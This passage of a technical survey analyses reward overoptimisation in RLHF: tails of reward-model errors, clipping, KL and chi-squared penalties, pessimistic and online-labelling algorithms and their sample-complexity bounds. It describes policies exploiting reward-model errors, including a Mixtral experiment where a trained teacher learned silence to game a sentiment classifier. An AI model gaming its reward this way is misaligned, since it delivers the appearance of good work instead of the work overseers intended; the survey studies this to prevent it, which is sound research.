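Real errors probably do depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains why optimising a learned reward too far lowers the true reward in practice. *Whether or Where?*, an October 2026 study of best-of-N selection with 13 learned reward models, offers a small piece of evidence. It reports that, on a benchmark of Python programming problems, the highest-scoring wrong answers looked polished, not malformed.

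### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text sampled from a reference policy.

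Another experiment searched directly for high-scoring sequences, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored only a few points above average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats to a policy's KL divergence from Llama and raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, the top fifth of scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, fits a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution is skewed and has several peaks. *BEACON* (2025) finds approximately normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional low outliers. These are harmless here because training moves probability away from them.

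All of this evidence comes from samples too small to tell us much about the rare events that matter. A sample of 16,000 responses gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and every row of the Pareto table relies on events of one in a million or rarer. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or check whether their estimates were stable.

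Zhou's data are toxicity scores, not rewards, but they show how easily estimates of tail heaviness can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change its tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Scores between 0 and 1 also seemed to have very heavy tails, but the tails were light after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. Even a perfect estimate of the index would not be enough to tell whether reward errors in RLHF are heavy-tailed, because the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but has an index of zero, the same as the normal distribution.

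Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavy tails, they therefore created them by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This keeps the ranking of responses, but at the eighth power it turns a score of 3 into 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty at β = 1. As the KL grew, the altered reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger second reward model rose and then collapsed. The powers also make the top scores much larger relative to β, so part of the effect may come from a weaker penalty rather than the shape of the tail.

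In their second experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 by feeding it raw tokens without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score again rose and then fell. The setting is artificial, but the result shows that training can reach scores that a test on ordinary responses would miss.

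### What clipping can and cannot do

Clipping the learned reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, since a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. How much it protects depends on the limit. In the Pareto example with β = 1 and rewards clipped at 5 points, the Gibbs policy gives responses with the maximum reward 17.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the reference policy. With rewards clipped at 20 points, the Gibbs policy gives them 84% of the time, compared with 0.0125% for the reference policy.

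A tight limit also removes the policy's reason to prefer an excellent response to one that just reaches the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If developers clip its profits and losses, it has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Some implementations also clip the log density ratio in the KL penalty, to keep rare samples from destabilising training. This weakens the penalty's protection against reward errors. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping the ratio reduces sampling noise but adds an error that does not vanish with more data. If the log ratio is capped at τ, the penalty for any response is at most βτ. With β = 0.1 and τ = 5, a policy that always gives the same response incurs a penalty of 0.5, whether that response's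 reference probability is one in a thousand or 10⁻²⁴⁹.

### A reference that only predicts trusted behaviour

The failure that Cohen and colleagues describe can occur even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It arises because a reference trained to imitate trusted people gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Imitation training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, but that does little to stop the reference from giving probability to such actions.

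The main theorem shows how little KL divergence a trained policy needs to exploit that probability. The reference is an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Any program that fits the trusted people's behaviour so far can be patched to switch, once some event E occurs, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If E has never happened, the original and patched programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't favour one over the other. The patched programs therefore keep at least 2⁻ᴸ of the predictor's posterior weight, where L is the length of the patch in bits.

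Once E occurs, a policy that follows the patch therefore diverges from the reference by at most L bits, or 0.69·L nats. For a 30-bit patch, the total divergence would be at most 21 nats, however long the policy then ran. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

The theorem assumes that the predictor doesn't rule out any computable policy. No real language model works this way, and the paper lists this as the main limitation of its negative results. Its experiment tests whether a real model also tends not to rule out simple behaviour.

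They used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without RLHF, to play a student in a conversation. The trained policy played the teacher, with the same Mixtral model as its reference, and earned reward when a separate classifier judged the student's replies positive. They had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

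The teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence encouraged the student to stay silent too, and an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added little more. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

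Cohen and colleagues infer that the policy was further from human conversation than from Mixtral. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is plausible, but nobody measured how often this happens. The experiment gives firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that a policy can use its KL budget once to start a simple pattern and then continue it while adding little KL divergence.

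They propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people assigns, and with the remaining probability it asks for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, this reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so limiting the KL divergence from the reference also limits the divergence from the trusted people. The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it for a language model.

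## How much data is needed with pessimism, without it, and with new labels

RLHF can fail when the reward model overrates responses that labellers rarely or never saw. Pessimism addresses this by lowering the scores of such responses. Developers can instead keep the plain reward model and collect enough labels to make it accurate on any response the policy might learn to give. They can also collect new labels on the responses that the policy has started to give. Recent theorems give sample sizes for each approach.

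Most of these theorems assume that labellers give noisy numerical ratings and that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Preference labels multiply the data needed by about e^B when rewards span B points, because a labeller who nearly always prefers the same response reveals little about how much better it is. When B is 1, this factor is under 3.

### The loss is quadratic in the reward error

Write f(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the reward error, and let π_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r* + t·f. As t rises from 0 to 1, π_t moves from the optimal policy π* to the trained policy π̂. For some t in that range,

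J(π*) − J(π̂) = Var_t(f) / (2β),

where Var_t is the variance under π_t. To see why, let ψ(t) = β·log E_π*[exp(t·f/β)]. The loss equals ψ′(1) − ψ(1). Since ψ(0) = 0, Taylor's theorem makes this half the second derivative of ψ at some intermediate t, and that derivative is Var_t(f)/β. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved a slightly looser bound, with the mean squared error E_t[f²]/β on the right.

The mean squared error of a fitted reward typically falls as 1/n on the distribution the n labels came from, so the loss can too. The argument for KL-ball coverage gave only a 1/√n rate because it dropped the KL term and bounded averages of f instead of f².

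The difficulty is that the variance is taken under π_t, which may put much of its probability on responses that neither π* nor the reference gives often. Coverage of π* does not control the error there, but the sign of the error can. The derivative of E_t[f²] with respect to t is Cov_t(f, f²)/β. If f is never positive, f² shrinks as f rises, so the covariance is at most zero and E_t[f²] is largest at t = 0. A reward that never exceeds the true one therefore satisfies

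J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[f²]/(2β) ≤ C·E_ref[f²]/(2β),

where C is the single-policy coverage constant. If f is never negative, E_t[f²] is largest at the other end, under π̂. That is useful when labellers judge the trained policy's own responses, and it is why algorithms that collect new labels often raise uncertain rewards instead of lowering them. This is called *optimism*. Ordinary RLHF makes errors of both signs, so neither inequality applies.

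### KL-PCB: pessimism on a fixed dataset

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) found this use of the sign and built a three-step algorithm, KL-PCB, on it.

1. Fit a reward function by least squares to ratings of the reference policy's responses.
2. Subtract from each estimated reward a penalty proportional to D(y)·√(log N/n). Here N counts the candidate reward functions, up to a small tolerance, and D²(y) is the D² coverage constant for the single response y.
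3. Return the Gibbs policy for the lowered reward.

With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the fitting error on every response, so the fitted reward minus the penalty never exceeds the true reward. Reaching a loss of δ then takes about D²_π*·log N/(βδ) ratings, where D²_π* is the average of D²(y) over responses from the optimal policy π*. Responses that π* rarely produces add little to this average unless the data cover them extremely poorly.

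For linear rewards with d features, the average of D²(y) under the reference is d, so D²_π* is at most C·d. Single-policy coverage is then enough even if there are far more possible responses than labels.

If responses share no features, the penalty for each one depends only on how many ratings it has. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* subtracts a penalty of √(4·log(40·S·A)/m) from the average of a response's m ratings, where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses, and the confidence level is 95%. With one prompt and two responses, the penalty is 0.42 after 100 ratings and 0.042 after 10,000. A response without ratings gets a reward of −1.

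In the earlier two-response example with a one-in-a-million bad response, ordinary RLHF can lose 0.47 at β = 0.036. KL-PCB gives the unseen response a reward of −1, so it almost never produces that response and loses almost nothing.

Pessimism leads to a loss when the unseen response is excellent. Suppose its true reward is 1 instead of 0. KL-PCB still avoids it, but at β = 0.036 the loss is only 0.025, because the KL penalty offsets most of the extra reward the optimal policy gains. At β = 0.02 the loss rises to 0.22. Coverage of π* is extremely poor in both cases, with C between 500,000 and a million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a small dataset.

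Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that, for any C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)) and small enough δ, every algorithm needs at least about C·log N/(βδ) ratings on some problem with coverage constant C. They conclude that single-policy coverage is both sufficient and necessary for the fast rate, where "necessary" means that the sample size must grow in proportion to C. C is always finite here because the cap on density ratios limits it to exp(1/β).

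In simulations with two responses, KL-PCB's loss fell at close to the predicted 1/n rate. An experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared a uniform reference with one that gave an extra half of its probability to a single label. The losses under the two references differed clearly on small datasets, and the gap closed as the datasets grew.

Wenhao Zhan and colleagues had already combined pessimism with preference data in 2023, but Song and colleagues judged their method intractable. KL-PCB has a simpler form, and its analysis also extends to preference pairs, but it still requires computing D(y) for every response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point to heuristic approximations for neural networks, though their guarantee does not cover a heuristic penalty that is sometimes too small.

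### Strong and weak regularisation

A bound proportional to 1/(βn) grows without limit as β shrinks, although algorithms can learn from data without any KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* explains what happens in between. For S prompts and A responses without shared features, the loss of KL-PCB is at most of order

- SAC/(βn) under strong regularisation, when β is above √(SAC/n);
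- √(SAC/n) under weak regularisation, when β is below it.

The theorems hide logarithmic factors. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do better in either case, apart from those factors.

The two formulas give the same loss when that loss equals β. Suppose SAC is 1,000 and β is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is about 0.32 with 10,000 ratings and 0.1 with 100,000. Beyond 100,000 ratings, the fast rate applies, and a million ratings reduce the loss to 0.01, compared with 0.032 at the slow rate.

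A two-response calculation in Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the rate switches. Let the reference give two responses equally often, and suppose the data cannot tell which one is better by a margin Δ. The safest policy keeps giving each of them half the time, and its loss is

β·log cosh(Δ/(2β)).

When Δ is much smaller than β, the loss is close to Δ²/(8β). The optimal policy then also splits its answers almost evenly, so not knowing which response is better adds little loss. When Δ is much larger than β, the optimal policy nearly always gives the better response and the loss is close to Δ/2. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.0005 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.43 for a margin of 1. Since n ratings can resolve margins down to about 1/√n, the loss is of order 1/(βn) when Δ is much smaller than β and 1/√n when it is much larger.

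The lower bound for strong regularisation applies this idea to many responses at once. Each response has a reward slightly above or below 1/2, and each one the learner gets wrong adds to the loss.

The weak case needs a different construction. If one of the A responses is best and the reference is uniform, C equals A, and the standard argument gives a bound of only √(SC/n), without the factor √A. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity* instead makes a third of the responses equally good and the rest slightly worse. Under a KL penalty, π* spreads its probability over all the good responses, so C is only about 3, but the learner still has to sort A responses into good and bad.

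These results imply that the faster rate from the KL penalty helps only once the loss is below β. A training run with β = 0.05 and a loss of several tenths of a point is in the weak regime, where reaching that loss takes as many samples, up to logarithmic factors, as pessimistic learning without a penalty.

### Greedy sampling: a fixed dataset without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the plain method of fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and returning its Gibbs policy. The paper calls this *greedy sampling* because it uses the fitted reward unchanged. The policy is still random, so it does not always pick the highest-scoring response.

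Their argument uses the cap of exp(1/β) on a Gibbs policy's density ratios. Data that cover the reference therefore also cover π*, π̂ and every policy between them, up to that factor. For Bradley–Terry preferences, their theorem guarantees a loss of δ from

(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·log N/δ

labelled pairs, multiplied by a constant for how well the pairs cover the reference policy and a term for the chosen confidence level. That constant should be 1 when the reference policy generates the pairs. However, the paper defines it with the frequencies in the dataset itself, which would make it infinite as soon as one possible response is missing.

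At β = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.1, the formula gives 8×10¹¹·log N pairs. The variance formula for the loss gives a better bound. The cap applies to π_t as well, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ exp(1/β)·Var_ref(f)/(2β).

The same target then requires a reward error variance of about 9×10⁻⁷ under the reference policy, which takes roughly 10⁶ × log N pairs, multiplied by a moderate constant.

Wu and colleagues prove only upper bounds, which do not establish that an exponential factor is necessary. The evidence that it is necessary comes from the earlier example in which all responses are equally good, where plain RLHF can fail until the dataset reaches about exp(1/β) pairs. The correct exponent is therefore 1/β for a reward model that may fit unseen responses arbitrarily, and the 2/β in the theorem is an artifact of the proof.

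That example depends on a reward model that happens to score an unseen response too high. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, published in November 2026, proves that a learner can fail even when it gives every unseen response a score of zero.

In this construction, a success is worth one point. The reference gives a main response half the time, and this response succeeds 75% of the time. Many rare responses share the other half of the probability equally, and each succeeds 50% of the time. The dataset contains about as many ratings as there are rare responses, so each rare response has half a rating on average.

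About 15% of the rare responses have exactly one rating, a success. The plain method estimates their reward as 1 and the main response's as about 0.75. With 100,000 rare responses and β = 0.02, the policy it produces nearly always gives one of these overrated responses. The loss is about 0.29, of which 0.25 is lost reward. The theorem guarantees an expected loss of at least 0.09 for all β up to roughly 1/(4·log m), where m is the number of rare responses.

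The data cover the optimal policy well throughout, because π* mostly gives the main response. Song and colleagues had asked for a lower bound of this kind, and the setting here differs from theirs only in using ratings instead of preferences. Pessimism prevents the failure because it also penalises responses with a single rating. As in the earlier example with a billion bad responses, the construction treats the rare responses as unrelated.

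Uneven sampling causes this failure. Liu shows that when the learner can sample every response equally often, the plain method reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithms, however small some of the reference probabilities are. But the required sample size grows with the number of responses.

### Decisions with several steps

The results so far treat a whole response as one decision. A conversation or a task that uses tools has several steps, and the environment's reactions add randomness between them.

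Hao and colleagues study *Q-learning* in this setting. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward for every combination of state and action, and updates one estimate after each observed step. Their first algorithm, KLQ, changes only how it computes the value of a state. Instead of the highest estimate among the available actions, it uses the soft maximum β·log E_ref[exp(Q/β)], where Q is the estimated future reward. For S states, A actions and H steps with rewards of at most 1 each, it reaches a loss of δ from about

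exp(H(H+1)/β)·H⁸·SAC/(βδ)

observed steps. With H = 10 and β = 1, the exponential is 6×10⁴⁷. At β = 10 it is 60,000.

The H² in the exponent comes from multiplying density ratios across steps. With L steps left, the future reward can vary by up to L, and the proof bounds the density ratio at that step by exp(2L/β). Multiplying these bounds over all H steps gives exp(H(H+1)/β).

The second algorithm, KLPQ, subtracts an uncertainty penalty at each update and never lowers an estimate. Its bound, H⁷·SAC/(βδ), does not contain the exponential. When every estimate is too low, the error in a state's value is at most the average error of the actions that π* takes there. The bound can therefore be proved without comparing the trained policy's actions with the optimal ones, and no density ratios accumulate.

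Hao and colleagues give no lower bounds, so they do not show that KLQ really needs that much data. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* gives a reason to suspect that the squared exponent comes from the method of proof. It bounds how well the reference covers the optimal policy's whole path at once. Any event that has probability p under π* has probability at least

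exp(−2.75·H/β)·p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference, where H is now the effective horizon, the average length of a path. At β = 6H, something that happens on 1% of the optimal policy's paths also happens on at least 0.006% of the reference's. No separate coverage assumption is needed.

For β of at least 1.4H, the paper's pessimistic algorithm needs about KCH³/(βδ) samples, where K is the number of state–action pairs. A lower bound matches this when the distribution of the sampled pairs is fixed in advance. Whether a learner needs pessimism when β is this large remains open. In the paper's simulations at β = 8H, the plain method lost less than both pessimistic versions, but the author does not consider the family of problems tested informative about this question.

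### Pessimism with a forward KL penalty

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, apply the same pessimistic recipe to a forward KL penalty. The optimal policy is then

π*(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r*(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For S prompts and A responses, their bound on the sample size is of order C²·SA/(βδ). The lower bound is SA/(βδ), so it is not yet clear how much the coverage constant matters.

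C can be far larger under forward KL than under reverse KL, because exp(1/β) no longer limits it. Suppose a response with reference probability 10⁻⁶ earns 1 point and every other response earns half a point. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under forward KL gives the rare response 80% of the time, so C is 800,000. The optimal policy under reverse KL gives it 0.015% of the time, so C is about 150. The fast rate is therefore less useful under forward KL when good responses are rare.

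### New labels on the policy's own responses

A few hundred new labels are enough to correct the policy in the two-response example. At β = 0.036, the policy trained on the faulty reward gives the bad response half the time. Suppose labellers compare 200 new pairs of its responses. About 100 pairs contain one good and one bad response, and labellers prefer the good one in 62% of these on average. These comparisons give an estimate of the reward gap with a standard error of about 0.2. The retrained policy would still give the bad response more than 1% of the time only if the estimate were off by more than 0.83, or about four standard errors. A dataset sampled from the reference policy would need around half a million pairs to include the bad response once.

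The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues uses this to prove a guarantee for a two-stage algorithm that needs only one round of new labels.

1. Label responses from the reference policy, fit a reward and compute its Gibbs policy.
2. Label responses from this intermediate policy, fit the reward again to all the data and return the new Gibbs policy.

The first stage needs about D²/β² labels and the second about 1/(βδ), each multiplied by log N. D² is the coverage constant over all responses, not only those of π*. The first stage estimates the reward to within β on every response. The density ratios between the intermediate policy and the other relevant policies are then at most e⁴, or about 55, so the second stage can sample from the intermediate policy and cover them all.

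D² affects only the first stage, so its contribution to the label count is additive. With D² = 4,096, β = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.001, the two stages need 420,000 × log N labels. A bound proportional to D²/(βδ) would give 41 million. At a target loss of 0.1, both formulas give about 410,000, so the second stage saves labels only when the target loss is below β.

The paper also proves a bound under KL-ball coverage, of order C_ball·log N/(βδ), where C_ball is the coverage constant for the KL ball. This improves on the C_ball²/δ² bound that follows from Song and colleagues' theorem. But C_ball still multiplies the whole expression, and the paper leaves open whether it could be a separate added term instead. Neither bound is useful with constants like the 10²⁴⁷ calculated earlier for language models.

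*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs no coverage assumption. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, collects a new rating in every round and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. This optimism makes the squared error largest under the current policy, which also supplies the next response to be rated. If the error there is small, the loss is small too; otherwise, the next rating is informative.

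The total loss over T rounds, called *regret*, is of order (d_E/β)·log(N·T). The *eluder dimension* d_E measures how often a reward model that fits all earlier data can still be wrong about new data. Up to a logarithmic factor, it is about d for linear rewards with d features. When responses share no features, it is about the number of responses. The theorem is for ratings, but the authors expect standard techniques to extend it to preferences.

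In the table, δ is the target loss, and the formulas leave out constants and most logarithmic factors. S is the number of prompts in the single-step rows and the number of states in the multi-step rows.

| Method | Sample size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed dataset, with pessimism** | | |
| KL-PCB | D²_π*·log N/(βδ) | C·log N/(βδ) |
| KL-PCB, no shared features | SAC/(δ·max(δ, β)) | Same |
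| KLPQ, H steps | H⁷·SAC/(βδ) | Not given |
| Pessimistic value iteration, β ≥ 1.4H | KCH³/(βδ) | Same |
| Forward KL, no shared features | C²·SA/(βδ) | SA/(βδ) |
| **Fixed dataset, without pessimism** | | |
| Greedy sampling | exp(2/β)·log N/(βδ) | Not given |
| KLQ, H steps | exp(H(H+1)/β)·H⁸·SAC/(βδ) | Not given |
| **New labels** | | |
| Two stages | (D²/β² + 1/(βδ))·log N | log N/(βδ) |
| Two stages, KL-ball coverage | C_ball·log N/(βδ) | Not given |
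| KL-UCB | d_E·log N/(βδ) | log N/(βδ) |

The lower bounds in the last group come from the 2024 paper and apply when δ is below β.

### What new labels miss

Labelling the policy's own responses corrects overrated responses, because the policy produces them, but not underrated responses that the policy avoids. Suppose again that a response with reference probability 10⁻⁶ deserves 1 point and all others deserve half a point, but the reward model gives the rare response 0. At β = 0.02, the policy would essentially never produce that response, so the loss would stay at 0.22 however many rounds of labelling followed.

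Some exploration is therefore necessary. The two-stage algorithm explores only in its first stage, which must be large enough to determine the reward of every response. KL-UCB explores through its bonus, which makes the policy try responses whose rewards are uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a version with new labels that uses neither a bonus nor a large first stage. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference, so exploration comes from the reference responses. The regret still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor of exp(1/β).

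To interpret that factor, suppose one response is half a point better than the rest. The optimal policy uses it often only if its reference probability is at least about exp(−1/(2β)). Sampling from the reference will eventually find any response that meets this threshold, but at β = 0.02 this can take 7×10¹⁰ pairs.

In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues found that their method had only slightly higher regret than optimistic ones. However, they used β = 1, where exp(1/β) is just 2.7. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the untrained reference policy loses at most 1/(8β), which is 0.125 when β = 1. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about small values of β, where the exponential factor would matter.

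The number of labels needed for exploration also depends on how many mistakes are possible. In the example with a billion unrelated bad responses, each new label corrects only one response, and the policy then moves to another. The eluder dimension is about a billion in this case, and optimism does not help. Both KL-UCB and the two-stage algorithm depend on a reward model that generalises from labelled responses to new ones.

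Even with such generalisation, the guarantees require large samples. For linear rewards with 4,096 features, d_E and log N are each about 4,096. At β = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.1, KL-UCB's bound is about 1.7 billion ratings, and KL-PCB's is C times that. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that developers have trained leading open-source chatbots on fewer than 100,000 samples. The theorems show how the amount of data needed changes with β, coverage and the target loss, but not why so few labels have been enough in practice.

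## Penalties that limit the density ratio directly

Pessimism and new labels both correct the reward that training maximises, but a developer can also keep the reward and change the penalty. The KL penalty uses only the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. A response that is a million times more likely under the policy therefore adds 13.8β to the penalty whenever the policy produces it. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, so the same response adds about 500,000β.

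### The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty

The objective with this penalty is

E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)·χ²(π), where χ²(π) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal policy,

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, λ is at least −β, because otherwise every ratio would exceed 1. So no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β.

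Huang and colleagues mostly work with a mixed penalty, which adds β·KL to the chi-squared term. Writing z for the density ratio, the optimal policy then satisfies

r̂(y) = β·(z + log z) + constant.

Some response has a ratio of at most 1, and rewards differ by at most R, so the largest ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β. For R = 1, this gives the following upper bounds on z.

| β | KL: exp(1/β) | Mixed, simple bound: 1 + 1/β | Mixed, exact bound |
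|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 | 4.9×10⁸ | 21 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 5×10²¹ | 51 | 47 |

Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by one point and is right about everything else. At β = 0.05, the policy can produce that response 99.8% of the time under the KL penalty, but only 0.0018% of the time under the mixed penalty. KL is a much weaker penalty at the same β, and a developer could raise β, so this difference alone doesn't make the mixed penalty better. The argument for chi-squared depends on its guarantees about the true reward.

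### Why it works as pessimism

Let C_π = 1 + χ²(π), the average density ratio under π. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the reward error is then

E_π[|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(C_π·ε).

For any positive β, √(C_π·ε) is at most (β/2)·C_π + ε/(2β), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Therefore

E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·C_π ≤ E_π[r*] + ε/(2β).

The left side is the chi-squared objective, up to a constant. For every policy, it overstates the true reward by at most ε/(2β), so maximising it amounts to maximising a conservative estimate, whereas the KL objective has no comparable bound.

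Now let π̂ be the policy that maximises this objective and π° any policy we want to compare it with. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π°,

E_π°[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ √(C_π°·ε) + (β/2)·C_π° + ε/(2β).

The bound no longer contains the coverage of π̂ itself, which single-policy coverage could not control under KL. Huang and colleagues call the term proportional to β *bias*, the loss from holding the policy back from good responses that the reference rarely gives. They call the term proportional to 1/β *overoptimisation*, the loss from exploiting errors in the reward. Choosing β = √(ε/C_π°) balances the two and makes the whole bound 2·√(C_π°·ε). The shortfall is in true reward, with no penalty subtracted.

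In the two-response example with a one-in-a-million bad response, ε is 10⁻⁶ and a policy that always gives the good response has C close to 1, so the recommended β is 0.001. The chi-squared policy then gives the bad response 0.05% of the time and falls short by 0.00025, well within the bound of 0.002. With a KL penalty at the same β, the policy gives the bad response every time. The KL policy already gives the bad response half the time at β = 0.036, while β must fall to about 10⁻⁶ before the chi-squared policy does.

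### χPO

A developer could put the chi-squared penalty into PPO. Huang and colleagues instead build it into DPO, and call the result χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. DPO reads a policy's implied reward off its density ratios as β·log z. χPO replaces log z with the link function φ(z) = z + log z, and maximises the average over labelled pairs of

log σ(clip[β·φ(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β·φ(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

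where "clip" limits the difference to between −2R and 2R.

The method needs the log term, which comes from the KL part of the penalty. With chi-squared alone, the optimal policy gives probability zero to every response whose reward is below λ. A reward slightly below λ and one far below it then produce the same policy, so the policy no longer determines the reward. With the log term, the optimal policy never assigns zero probability, and every reward difference corresponds to a difference in φ. The guarantee is the same for any positive weight on KL, however small.

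χPO has no separate reward model, but its policy exactly maximises the mixed objective for its own implied reward. The argument above therefore carries over, with the implied reward in place of r̂. With high probability, the shortfall against every comparator π° is at most of order

V·e^(2R)·√(C_π°·log|Π|/n) + β·C_π° + V²·e^(4R)·log|Π|/(βn),

where n is the number of labelled pairs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With the best β for a given comparator, only the first term matters, and the shortfall falls as 1/√n.

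The theorem assumes that preferences between pairs of reference responses follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty, and that no candidate's implied rewards differ by more than V between two responses to the same prompt. A developer can enforce the limit V by discarding policies that exceed it or, less exactly, by clipping.

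The limit on V keeps every candidate's density ratio below roughly V/β, but this bound alone does not give the theorem's result. A proof that used only the bound would give a shortfall of order n^(−1/3) at best. With a million pairs and all constants ignored, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 from the theorem.

The factor e^(2R) comes from using preference labels, as mentioned earlier, and unlike the exp(R/β) that causes trouble under KL, it does not grow as β shrinks. It is 7.4 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is still weak when true rewards span many points. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 2 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires around 44,000·log|Π| pairs, leaving out the unspecified constant.

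### When preferences are circular

The guarantee depends on the labels coming from a reward. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no response is best, and the usual goal is a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that covering such a policy is not enough, whatever the algorithm. They construct two problems that differ only in their preferences, and in both the reference covers a minimax winner with a constant of at most 2. Yet for any dataset size, every algorithm will, on at least one of the problems, return a policy that some other policy beats at least 53% of the time on average.

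A policy is a minimax winner only if no challenger beats it, so the data must also contain information about the challengers. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that fits a preference model and then repeatedly trains the policy against its latest version. It succeeds if, for every policy, the reference covers some response strategy that is nearly the best reply to it. This condition lies between single-policy and global coverage.

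### Fast learning without pessimism

In the paper that introduced KL-PCB, Zhao and colleagues also study penalties of the form β·E_ref[f(π/π_ref)]. KL uses f(z) = z·log z, and half the chi-squared divergence uses f(z) = (z − 1)²/2. Their theorem requires the second derivative of f to be at least α everywhere, for some constant α > 0. The second derivative is always 1 for chi-squared and 1 + 1/z for the mixed penalty, so both meet this condition. KL does not, because its second derivative is 1/z, which goes to zero as the ratio z grows.

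Under this condition the ordinary method works: fit the reward by least squares and return the optimal policy for it, with no pessimistic adjustment. A loss of δ takes about log N/(αβδ) ratings, where N counts the candidate rewards, and a lower bound matches this. No coverage constant appears. The proof shows that the loss is at most

E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]/(2αβ).

Here the average is over the reference policy's own responses, where the reward model is accurate, whereas the corresponding average under KL is over a policy between π* and π̂. In the MNIST experiment, the gap between the losses under the two reference policies closed faster with the chi-squared penalty than with the KL penalty.

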